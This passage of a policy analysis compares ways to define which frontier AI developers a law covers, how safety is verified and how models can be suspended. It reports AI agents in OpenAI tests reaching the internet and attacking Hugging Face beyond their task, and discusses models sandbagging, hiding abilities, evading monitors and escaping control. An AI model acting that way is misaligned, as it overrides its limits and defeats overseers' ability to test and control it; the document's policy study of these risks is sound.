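Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, the amount it needs after *t* years is:

10^26 ÷ 6^t

After one year, the compute needed for the capability would be about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, and after two years about 2.8 × 10^24. It would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. A legislature that wanted to keep covering the capability would have to divide its threshold by six every year.

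The rate may vary with scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, one design saves only about a tenth of the computation at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A small developer would then gain less than the average suggests, and the estimate for the second year is less certain than the one for the first. Even at half the rate, a threefold improvement each year, the requirement would fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years.

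Cheaper chips cause the opposite error, because more companies can afford 10^26 operations, including companies whose models are far behind the best. California's legislators anticipated this in SB 1047 and added a second condition, that the training compute must have cost at least $100 million. Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier", the leading edge, which moves, and a fixed level of danger. A fixed number of operations gradually stops matching either, since it covers models that no longer lead and misses efficient ones that are as dangerous as those it was meant to cover.

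### Compute after training and at run time

Until 2024, developers used about 99% of a model's training compute for pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, relied much more on reinforcement learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025, observers estimated that the stages after pretraining took 10 to 20% of training compute. o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047.

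Kaplan's published figures, summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much the later stages of training can add. After pretraining, GPT-4o and o1 predicted text about equally well, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text considerably better than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The American thresholds count reinforcement learning, so the only difficulty is that it can add a lot of ability with comparatively few operations.

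None of the thresholds counts computation at run time, when the finished model is working. Models like o1 do better on many tasks if they have longer to reason, and a developer can also run many copies together. Suppose 1,200 agents, about as many as in the Hugging Face incident, each write 10 million tokens with the 500-billion-parameter model described above. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the whole effort would need:

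1,200 × 10^7 tokens × 10^12 operations ≈ 1.2 × 10^22

This is one five-thousandth of the computation used to train the model, so adding it to the total would make almost no difference. Counting every operation in a model's lifetime would not work either, because a harmless chatbot would exceed the threshold once enough people had used it. The danger at run time depends on what the agents are doing and who is watching them, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

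### Measuring capability instead

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model becomes too dangerous without extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with only basic technical training to create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer can test for this by having novices simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing their success rates. Such a threshold would not become weaker as training became more efficient, because it would still cover a small, cheap model that could help a novice build such a weapon.

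The tests are often too weak to prove that the law applies to a model. In a hypothetical trial with 20 novices in each group, six might succeed with the model and three without it. The success rates are 30% and 15%, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +40 percentage points. The result is compatible with a useless model and with one that greatly increases the danger. A company can treat such a result as a reason for caution, but a regulator would struggle to defend it in court.

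Evaluators can remain uncertain even with better access to evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a capability that a legislature might well want to use as a trigger. METR saw confidential evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so nobody else could check the conclusion.

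Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. LawAI wants companies' reports on internal use to mention any difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in realistic work. It is disputed how often models deliberately underperform, but this would especially weaken a rule that uses a model's abilities to decide whether the law covers it. If a model that is already covered hides an ability, its developer may choose the wrong safeguards, but later checks may still reveal the mistake. Those checks may never happen if the hidden ability is what would have brought the model under the law.

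Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers would also have an incentive not to look for dangerous abilities, because a company could stay outside the law that way. The public currently depends on these companies for most of what it knows about these abilities. Dangerous properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

These problems are less serious if another test has already brought the company under the law. The company must then run evaluations regardless of what they show, and the results determine which safeguards it needs, as under the EU's code of practice. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. This is a sensible backstop for unusually efficient models, though it depends on someone noticing them.

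### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to companies because of what they spend. Their example is a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The reasoning has four premises:

1. The new dangers of frontier AI arise mainly in the few companies that build the most capable systems, five to ten of them in the United States.
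2. Nobody can yet specify in a statute which properties make a model dangerous. Compute is an increasingly poor proxy, and the meaning of direct tests is disputed.
3. Some of the dangers are not properties of a model at all.
4. Companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do, and legislators without technical training can keep track of them.

They conclude that a law should cover the large developers and regulate their risky activities as a whole, but they leave open how strict it should be.

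The third premise is easy to support. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage the monitoring software, or a company might quietly abolish the committee meant to restrain it. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and the other is a weak model that has it. OpenAI's failure to run its monitoring software during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack was also a fact about the company.

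Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions. A failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky, whereas a pill normally stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. The comparison fits models that a company keeps updating and running on its own servers, but it fits less well when the company has published a model's weights, because it can no longer change what it has released.

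Regulating the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adapt their models, so a duty that applies to each new model can lead to disputes about whether a changed model counts as new. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or running.

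However, the third premise does not show that spending is the right trigger, because a law could instead cover any company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations and then regulate everything the company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this as a reasonable intermediate step. The case for a spending test must therefore rest on the second and fourth premises, and Anthropic's disclosure has strengthened the second. Kaplan also described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though many individual models need less of it than outsiders thought. A company's total spending, which includes the cost of thousands of experiments, may therefore be a better guide to whether it is at the frontier than the size of any one training run.

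### Small firms, spin-offs, open weights and foreign developers

The first premise is the weakest, because it may not stay true. A spending threshold can become outdated in much the same way as a compute threshold. If the training compute for some dangerous capability costs $1 billion today, and the amount of compute needed falls sixfold each year, the cost would be about $170 million in a year and $28 million in two, even if chips got no cheaper. A $1 billion test would still cover the leading companies, but not a start-up that had reached the level that worried lawmakers two years earlier.

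Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this, but reply that the leading companies would still pose risks of their own, such as deception by the most capable agents, so rules for them would be necessary even if not sufficient. They admit that they have no very good answer for the rest. A second set of rules for companies just behind the frontier might work for a while. Restricting who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt it would work without close cooperation between states. They are more confident about using AI to strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

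A company might also try to escape the law by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, each below the limit. Courts and regulators already address this in banking, bankruptcy and labour law by treating firms under common control as one. With so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would be conspicuous. The FRONTIER Act adds the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates to its own, but its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, which is probably a drafting mistake and would be easy to correct. A real spin-off is harder to deal with, because rules about common control don't apply when, for example, twenty researchers who know a large laboratory's best ideas leave to found their own company.

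Open-weight developers publish their models for anyone to download. A spending test can cover a large developer when it decides whether to publish, but not someone who later downloads the model and removes its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. A compute threshold might work slightly better in theory, because the FRONTIER Act counts the original training together with later modifications. But treating every hobbyist who modifies a large open model as a frontier developer would be unreasonable, and finding them all would be impossible.

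Foreign developers can be just as hard to reach. The FRONTIER Act applies to companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". If a foreign company sells access to its models in the United States, a regulator could threaten its income from customers there. A company that only posts its weights online may have no American customers or income. American officials could not easily inspect its accounts to check a spending test, or its data centres to check a compute test, so enforcing either test would require help from other governments.

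### The FRONTIER Act's three classes

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act determines coverage by both compute and company size. The test uses the revenue and AI spending of a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, and is recalculated on the first day of each month.

| Class | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
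|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | Same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Developers in the large classes would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits, and the largest would also face assessments by licensed outside bodies. The spending test for a large developer is easier to meet than Ball and Ramakrishnan's, since $1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year. But a developer must also meet the revenue test, so a laboratory that spends billions on a powerful model and sells nothing would stay in the lowest class. SB 53 has a similar gap, because it reserves its additional duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.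 Revenue is a fair measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a company with no products may be doing its most dangerous work entirely internally.

All three classes also depend on the 10^26 threshold. A company whose state-of-the-art models all fell below it would not count as a frontier developer, however much it spent. Companies that have already trained a model above the threshold would remain covered, but their safety frameworks would only have to cover their frontier models.

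The regulator could not fix this, because the under secretary of commerce who would review the thresholds at least every two years could only raise them. This is reasonable for the dollar amounts, since inflation and the growth of the industry would otherwise bring more and more companies under the law. It also reassures start-ups that an official will not extend the law to them later. But it makes little sense for compute. The under secretary would have to consider advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, but would have no power to lower it. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a given capability would shrink 36-fold between reviews two years apart. Only Congress could lower the threshold, whereas the European Commission may move the EU's threshold in either direction.

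To partly address the same problem in SB 53, LawAI has proposed requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, whether released, internal or still in training. LawAI notes that it is not publicly known whether the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack exceeded 10^26 operations, and it expects smaller models to surpass the present frontier soon. Under the proposal, a covered company would have to report incidents regardless of how much compute the model involved had used. But a company would be covered only if it had trained at least one model above the threshold, so the duty would extend to Anthropic's smaller models but not to a new developer that built capable models with less compute.

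A California bill introduced in December 2026, SB 27, comes closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's test. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill defines a very large frontier developer as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The definition given there has no revenue condition, so it would include a laboratory without products.

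### Four hypothetical developers

The next table applies three of these tests to invented cases. The last column uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure of $1 billion a year.

| Developer | EU threshold | FRONTIER Act | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company whose newest model took 8 × 10^25 operations | Covers the model, if sold in the EU | Covers the company if it has trained a larger model, but not this model | Covers the company |
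| A start-up that spends $100 million and matches last year's frontier with 2 × 10^25 operations | Covers the model, if sold in the EU | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year, has no revenue and is testing a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations | Disputed until the model is on the market | Lowest class only | Covers the company |
| A foreign laboratory that spends $300 million and publishes the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | Covers the model, if offered in the EU | Does not apply | Does not apply |

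The EU's threshold and the spending test fail in different cases, which is a reason for a law to apply when either is met. It could cover every company that spends more than $1 billion a year, and also any model that exceeds a compute threshold or shows a dangerous capability in tests. SB 27 and the FRONTIER Act instead apply their heavier duties only to developers that meet both of the conditions they set. This keeps the list of companies short, which suits a regulator with few staff, but each added condition gives developers another way to avoid those duties.

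Joining tests with "or" would cover more harmless models, especially as chips get cheaper. Toner and Fist suggest that a law could limit this problem by covering companies broadly and letting them earn an exemption. American copyright law does this for websites, which can avoid liability for what their users upload if they follow a procedure for removing it. A start-up with a model just over the threshold might only have to submit its compute figure and a standard set of test results, with no further duties unless these raised concerns. The exemption would still depend on the same imperfect tests, but a company could no longer benefit from skipping them.

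## Who must show that a model is safe enough

Once a law covers a developer, somebody has to judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. The evidence will often be inconclusive, and the outcome then depends on the *burden of proof*, the rule for which side loses when the question cannot be settled. If the government carries the burden, a developer may release a doubtful model unless officials can show that it is dangerous. Otherwise, the developer cannot release the model until it has shown that the model is safe.

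The regimes below run from the lightest burden on the developer to the heaviest.

| Regime | Example | Question | Who answers it | If the answer is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | SB 53 | How will the developer manage the risk? | The developer | The developer may go ahead |
| Compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, large developers | Did the developer follow its framework? | An auditor it hires | The developer may go ahead |
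| Licensed assessment | FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Is the framework good enough? | A private body with a federal licence | The developer may usually go ahead, but must explain its response |
| Prior approval | US drug law | Is the product safe enough to sell? | A government agency | The product stays off the market |

### From published frameworks to prior approval

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply this duty nationwide. A developer would set thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, test each frontier model against them, and use the results to decide whether to release the model and whether to use it internally. The Commerce Department would issue minimum requirements for frameworks, but the bill obliges it only to cover a list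 of topics, so the department could require a threshold without specifying how strict it must be.

When a company publishes its safety commitments, outsiders can notice if it breaks them, but the company can also change them. Under the bill, it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days after a major change. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks experience is a reason not to rely on such commitments. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

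Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made the latest promises on 29 September 2026, when they signed what President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking, admit outside assessors and have a board-level committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. A company that misleads the public about its practices can sometimes be punished under consumer-protection law, but Trump didn't name the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces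 much of that law, among the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to hire an outside compliance auditor every year and give it access to records, staff and systems. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, and the developer would publish a redacted copy of the report. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law released on 2 June, also calls for annual audits.

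Such an audit can find that a company skipped a test or left its monitoring switched off, but not that the company's commitments were too weak. If one developer's framework forbids release when a model escapes in 20 of 100 attempts and another's forbids it only when the model escapes in 60, both developers can pass.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* therefore distinguishes *compliance assurance* from *adequacy assurance*, which asks whether the framework itself is good enough. The FRONTIER Act would give the second task to an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. Once a very large developer had hired it, the process would run as follows:

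1. At least every six months, the IVO reports on the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for internal use. The developer and the Commerce Department receive the report at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do about any recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether this is enough.
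4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the department the main findings and the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

It is less clear what happens if the IVO's opinion is negative. The bill would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that refuse access or withhold a report, but it does not make inadequate safeguards a violation in themselves. The department's rules would have to specify when corrective action is mandatory, which might close part of the gap. Otherwise the main remedy is an emergency order, which requires an *imminent* catastrophic risk. A company with poor safeguards could probably keep operating if no catastrophe were imminent. ARI's complaint that no existing law or proposal requires developers' safety practices to be adequate is therefore nearly right, even for this bill, which comes closest to requiring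 it.

Requiring approval before release would put the burden of proof fully on the developer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires it for new medicines, so an inconclusive trial keeps a medicine off the market. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes a similar rule for frontier models. Either IVOs or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would review each model, and a model that failed could not be released.

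Sexton argues that the United States already has a form of approval that has no rules. On 12 June the government issued an export-control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. Officials later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. By Sexton's account, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and faced no such order. The two cases are good evidence that the government needs published criteria, but weaker evidence that it should approve every model in advance, because clear rules for emergencies could also have prevented the unequal treatment.

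The usual objection to requiring approval is delay. Sexton concedes that the FDA can take years, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. A frontier model may be out of date within months, so Sexton wants any decision to block one to be time-limited and reversible. A harder problem is that approval before release would not have covered the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it. ARI avoids this problem by counting internal use as deployment.

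### Weighing catastrophe against benefits

An IVO needs a standard to judge against. The FRONTIER Act's is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In symbols, a model passes if:

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm

Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion a year and could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. It passes if the yearly probability is below 0.5%, since 0.5% of $10 trillion is $50 billion. Three competent assessors might reach these results:

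| Estimated probability per year | Expected loss per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | Passes |
| 1 in 250 | $40 billion | Passes |
| 1 in 50 | $200 billion | Fails |

They agree about the benefits and the size of the disaster but differ on its probability, which nobody can measure. Zero events in *n* trials still allow a rate of about 3/*n*, so showing from experience alone that the probability is below 0.5% would take about 600 years of operation by comparable models without a catastrophe. The developer also chooses its IVO, so it could look for one whose approved method tends to give low estimates. To counter this, the bill requires the department to revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy. That would deter careless IVOs, though the revocation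 might come only after the damage.

The test has a second problem, which better estimates would not solve. It compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, so a model can pass without a safeguard that is worth its cost. Suppose a further safeguard costing $5 billion would lower the probability from the 1 in 250 that one assessor estimated to 1 in 1,000. The expected loss would fall from $40 billion to $10 billion, a reduction worth six times the safeguard's cost. The model already passes without the safeguard, but the ALARP rule from industrial safety would require it because its cost is not out of proportion to the reduction in risk. Congress could fix the test by requiring every reduction in risk that is worth its cost, as well as a positive balance overall.

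If the catastrophe is human extinction, eight billion deaths at $10 million a life, roughly the figure that American agencies use, would count as a loss of $80,000 trillion. The model would then pass only if the yearly probability of extinction were below about one in 1.6 million, which no test could establish. A developer might reply that a risk so small falls outside the bill, which covers only "foreseeable and material" risks. Depending on how an IVO read that phrase, it could either reject the model because of this risk or leave the risk out of the calculation.

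In the standard's defence, any rule that allows a model to be released accepts some risk. Drug regulators approve medicines that kill a few patients if they save many more. However, patients can usually refuse a medicine, whereas most people exposed to an AI catastrophe would never have agreed to the risk. The bill also makes no distinction based on who receives the benefits. A fixed ceiling on the risk, such as one chance in 10,000 a year, would at least prevent a model from being allowed more risk because it is very profitable, but it would still depend on the same unmeasured probability.

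### What a safety case would have to show

A *safety case* forces a company to explain its estimate of that probability, though it does not make the probability measurable. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The company states an overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence and assumptions for each, so that a reviewer can look for the weakest step. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the early 1990s, following a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people.

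A safety case for loss of control might make the overall claim that a model will not escape its developer's control while it works on the company's own code. The case could try to rule out any of the three conditions that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names: ability, a harmful tendency, and a setting that provides the chance.

A developer could first argue that the model is unable to escape. The evidence would be tests in which the model failed to escape even when evaluators told it to and gave it as much help as they could. The developer would also have to show that the model was not underperforming on purpose. This argument gets weaker with each generation of models, and the attack on Hugging Face has made it hard to sustain for the strongest ones.

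Alternatively, the developer could accept that the model might try to escape and argue that the safeguards would stop it. A separate team would try to defeat the safeguards, for example by instructing the model to evade its monitors, and count how often it succeeded. The developer would then have to show that the safeguards are in place wherever the model runs, including in tests.

The claim that the model would not try to cause harm is the hardest to support. Good behaviour in realistic situations is evidence for it, but a model may recognise that it is being tested, and tests can miss a rare tendency. A developer also could not treat the three arguments as independent, because a model that can hide its abilities may also be able to deceive a monitor.

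The main advantage of a safety case over a general policy is that the company states in advance which observations would refute it. A safety case for OpenAI's hacking tests, for example, would have rested on the claim that the agents could not reach the internet. In late May a team saw agents do so, which showed that the claim was false, and the company would have had to stop the tests or write a new case.

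A written argument can also give false comfort. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, but one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review found that many of the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI company that wants to release its model will also be tempted to assume the model is safe, so the reviewer should be someone who loses nothing by rejecting the case.

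### What happens when evaluators disagree or run out of time

OpenAI and ARI both want federal evaluation of frontier models, but they place the burden of proof on opposite sides. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff. It could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a model. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

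Under ARI's plan, the regulator would set minimum standards for five areas of risk, including loss of control. From the start, it would check that each developer's framework was adequate and that the developer followed it. If someone disputed whether a safeguard was good enough, the developer would halt further development or deployment until the dispute was resolved. In later reviews, the regulator could change the technical rules but not lower the margin of safety.

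Both defaults have drawbacks. Under OpenAI's, developers could keep releasing unevaluated models if the government underfunded CAISI. ARI's would give a developer a strong reason to settle doubts quickly, but Congress would have to limit who may raise a dispute and how long it can last, or one stubborn examiner could stop a company's work. OpenAI also writes that democratic governments must determine the rules, not companies acting alone. Governments could do so and still leave each release decision to the developer, but then a damning evaluation would change a release only through publicity or the threat of a lawsuit.

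Anthropic's draft bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. Evaluation could then begin without waiting for a department to write rules and process applications. But no official could disqualify an evaluator that approved everything, and developers would have some reason to hire it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have brought outside evaluators into their companies, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Such evaluators can learn things that no published framework contains. But their access depends on the company's goodwill, and the company can redact what they publish. The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO a legal right to unredacted records, staff and systems, and require it to disclose any serious limits on that access in its report.

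### Private governance and liability

Many critics of licensing would leave the details to private bodies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the White House accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards self-regulation, though it left other questions unanswered. Private standards can change faster than statutes, and the companies have most of the technical knowledge. Sexton favours mandatory review but grants that private verifiers could make it harder for a president to punish a disfavoured company.

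Private governance works best if companies pay for the harm they cause. In principle, liability then gives a developer a reason to buy every safeguard that costs less than the damage it prevents, and no regulator has to estimate the risk beforehand. For ordinary harms this is a strong argument. For catastrophes it fails, because no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has assets of $300 billion. The $5 billion safeguard lowers the yearly probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points:

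- saving to society: 0.003 × $10 trillion = $30 billion
- saving to the company: 0.003 × $300 billion = $0.9 billion

A company that considered only its own losses would not buy the safeguard. Compulsory insurance could make it bear more of the cost, but the insurer would need the same unknown probability to set a premium. Liability also could not cover human extinction, because no court would remain to award damages.

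Liability is also uncertain for the smaller incidents where it should work best. Duball reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Duball also reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs rely on the state's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act and argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence.

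That statute was written for human hackers, and most of its offences require a person to have acted "knowingly". OpenAI can argue that no employee knew of the attack while it was happening. Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. If human employees had done the same, their employer might have been liable, but a model is not a legal person whose knowledge a court can readily attribute to its owner. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be the late-May warning, because a company that continues the tests when it knows its agents are getting onto the internet is closer to acting knowingly. Negligence fits the facts better because it requires only a lack of reasonable care, though a claimant would still have to prove a loss that the law compensates.

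Liability is more useful alongside regulation than in place of it, because audits and incident reports give injured people evidence they could not otherwise obtain. OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors", and ARI would not let a passed examination protect a developer in court. The FRONTIER Act, however, would bar lawsuits against a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. An IVO that followed the rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

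The reason for this immunity is that an IVO earning a few million dollars from an assessment could not insure itself against billions in damage, and without protection there might be no IVOs at all. ARI answers that an immune verifier has too little reason to be careful. It would allow limited protection while government examiners check the same developer, and withdraw it as the public comes to depend on the IVO's verdict instead. That seems a fair compromise, though IVOs would lose protection when their mistakes could do the most harm and insurance would cost the most.

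### Capture and the shortage of evaluators

Large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that only a handful of companies attended a briefing on an unpublished federal framework for frontier models. Smaller and open-source developers feared that it would favour closed models with a government seal of approval. High thresholds partly address this concern. ARI's plan, for instance, would apply only to developers that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Thresholds spare small firms the cost of compliance, but a developer too small for review might still lose hospitals and banks as customers if they came to insist on approved models. Small developers should therefore be able to request a review.

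Capture can also happen through fees. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece on the White House accord, Desai (2026) asked who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accredited auditors, but the question is a good one. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their IVOs. ARI proposes instead to pass the fees through a fund run by the regulator, rotate the verifiers, restrict job moves between verifiers and developers, and limit how much of a verifier's income can come from any one client.

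Because the market is so small, the last safeguard could leave developers with only one specialist verifier. Suppose the limit is 25% of a verifier's income, and five developers each need a verifier and pay the same fee. A verifier that does no other work needs at least four clients, so only one such firm can exist. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market. A general audit firm could easily meet the limit because most of its income comes from elsewhere, but it may know less about frontier models.

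ARI concludes that no healthy market for IVOs exists yet. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the government first licenses one with room for a client, so if none qualifies, the duty never begins. Annual reports by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would make the problem visible but would not solve it.

ARI would therefore start with government examiners and add private verifiers only where enough competent ones exist. In a second phase, each developer would undergo one examination by the government and one by an IVO it chooses. In a third, a second IVO, chosen by the government, would replace most government examinations, and a marked difference between the two results would prompt a review. Government examiners would still do some of the work in every phase, and private firms would never take over judgements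 about adequacy.

The government is short of evaluators too. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year. OpenAI wants faster hiring, competitive pay and grants for new assessment organisations. Money would help, but the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that need checking, and those companies can pay them more than any agency can. If CAISI could evaluate only ten of the 25 models submitted in a year, OpenAI's more lenient rule would let the other 15 be released unevaluated, while a stricter licensing rule would hold them back, including some that are harmless or useful.

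### What states could still require

Every federal plan has to specify what happens to the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. These are the main subjects of SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. "New" could mean duties that do not already exist, which would leave current ones in place, or any duty that federal law does not also impose.

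Developers have a reasonable case for a single set of rules. Three slightly different audits of the same framework would use up scarce evaluators without making anyone much safer. OpenAI would let federal law override state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal system was in place. ARI would accept compliance with a federal duty in place of a state one only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. Under its proposal, states could still demand more. ARI's approach keeps a remedy available if Congress sets weak standards, but companies would probably spend years in court over which duty protects the public better.

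The bill would leave laws of general application in place, including negligence law and computer-crime statutes. But it would bar states from imposing incident-reporting rules on any company that trains or owns an AI model, while its own reporting duty would cover only frontier developers and incidents with their frontier models. If a start-up lost control of a capable model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, federal law would not require a report, and a state might be unable to require one either.

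## Powers to suspend or recall a model

When a developer must prove a model is safe before release, the reviewer can wait for better evidence. Officials deciding whether to stop a model already in use may have only a few hours and a single incident report. The model keeps running while they wait, but stopping it abruptly cuts off customers who rely on it for their work. A law for such emergencies has to specify the minimum evidence needed to stop a model and how soon someone else must review the decision.

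### The American restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced two models off the market without any law written for the purpose. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

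The department relied on export-control law, which lets it send a company an "is informed" letter that immediately requires a licence for a particular export. It had used the same tool to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the law as a poor fit. One provision that Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Giving a foreigner controlled technology can count as an export even within the United States, but someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on Fable's answers.

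Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible, especially for answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But he notes that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

The facts were in dispute too. According to David Sacks, the former White House adviser, a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get round Fable's safeguards and make a cyberweapon work, and Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It adds that the flaws the model found were minor and that other public models could find them too. Outsiders could not tell who was right, because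 Commerce did not have to publish its evidence.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Four days later it lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 had been unavailable for 18 days.

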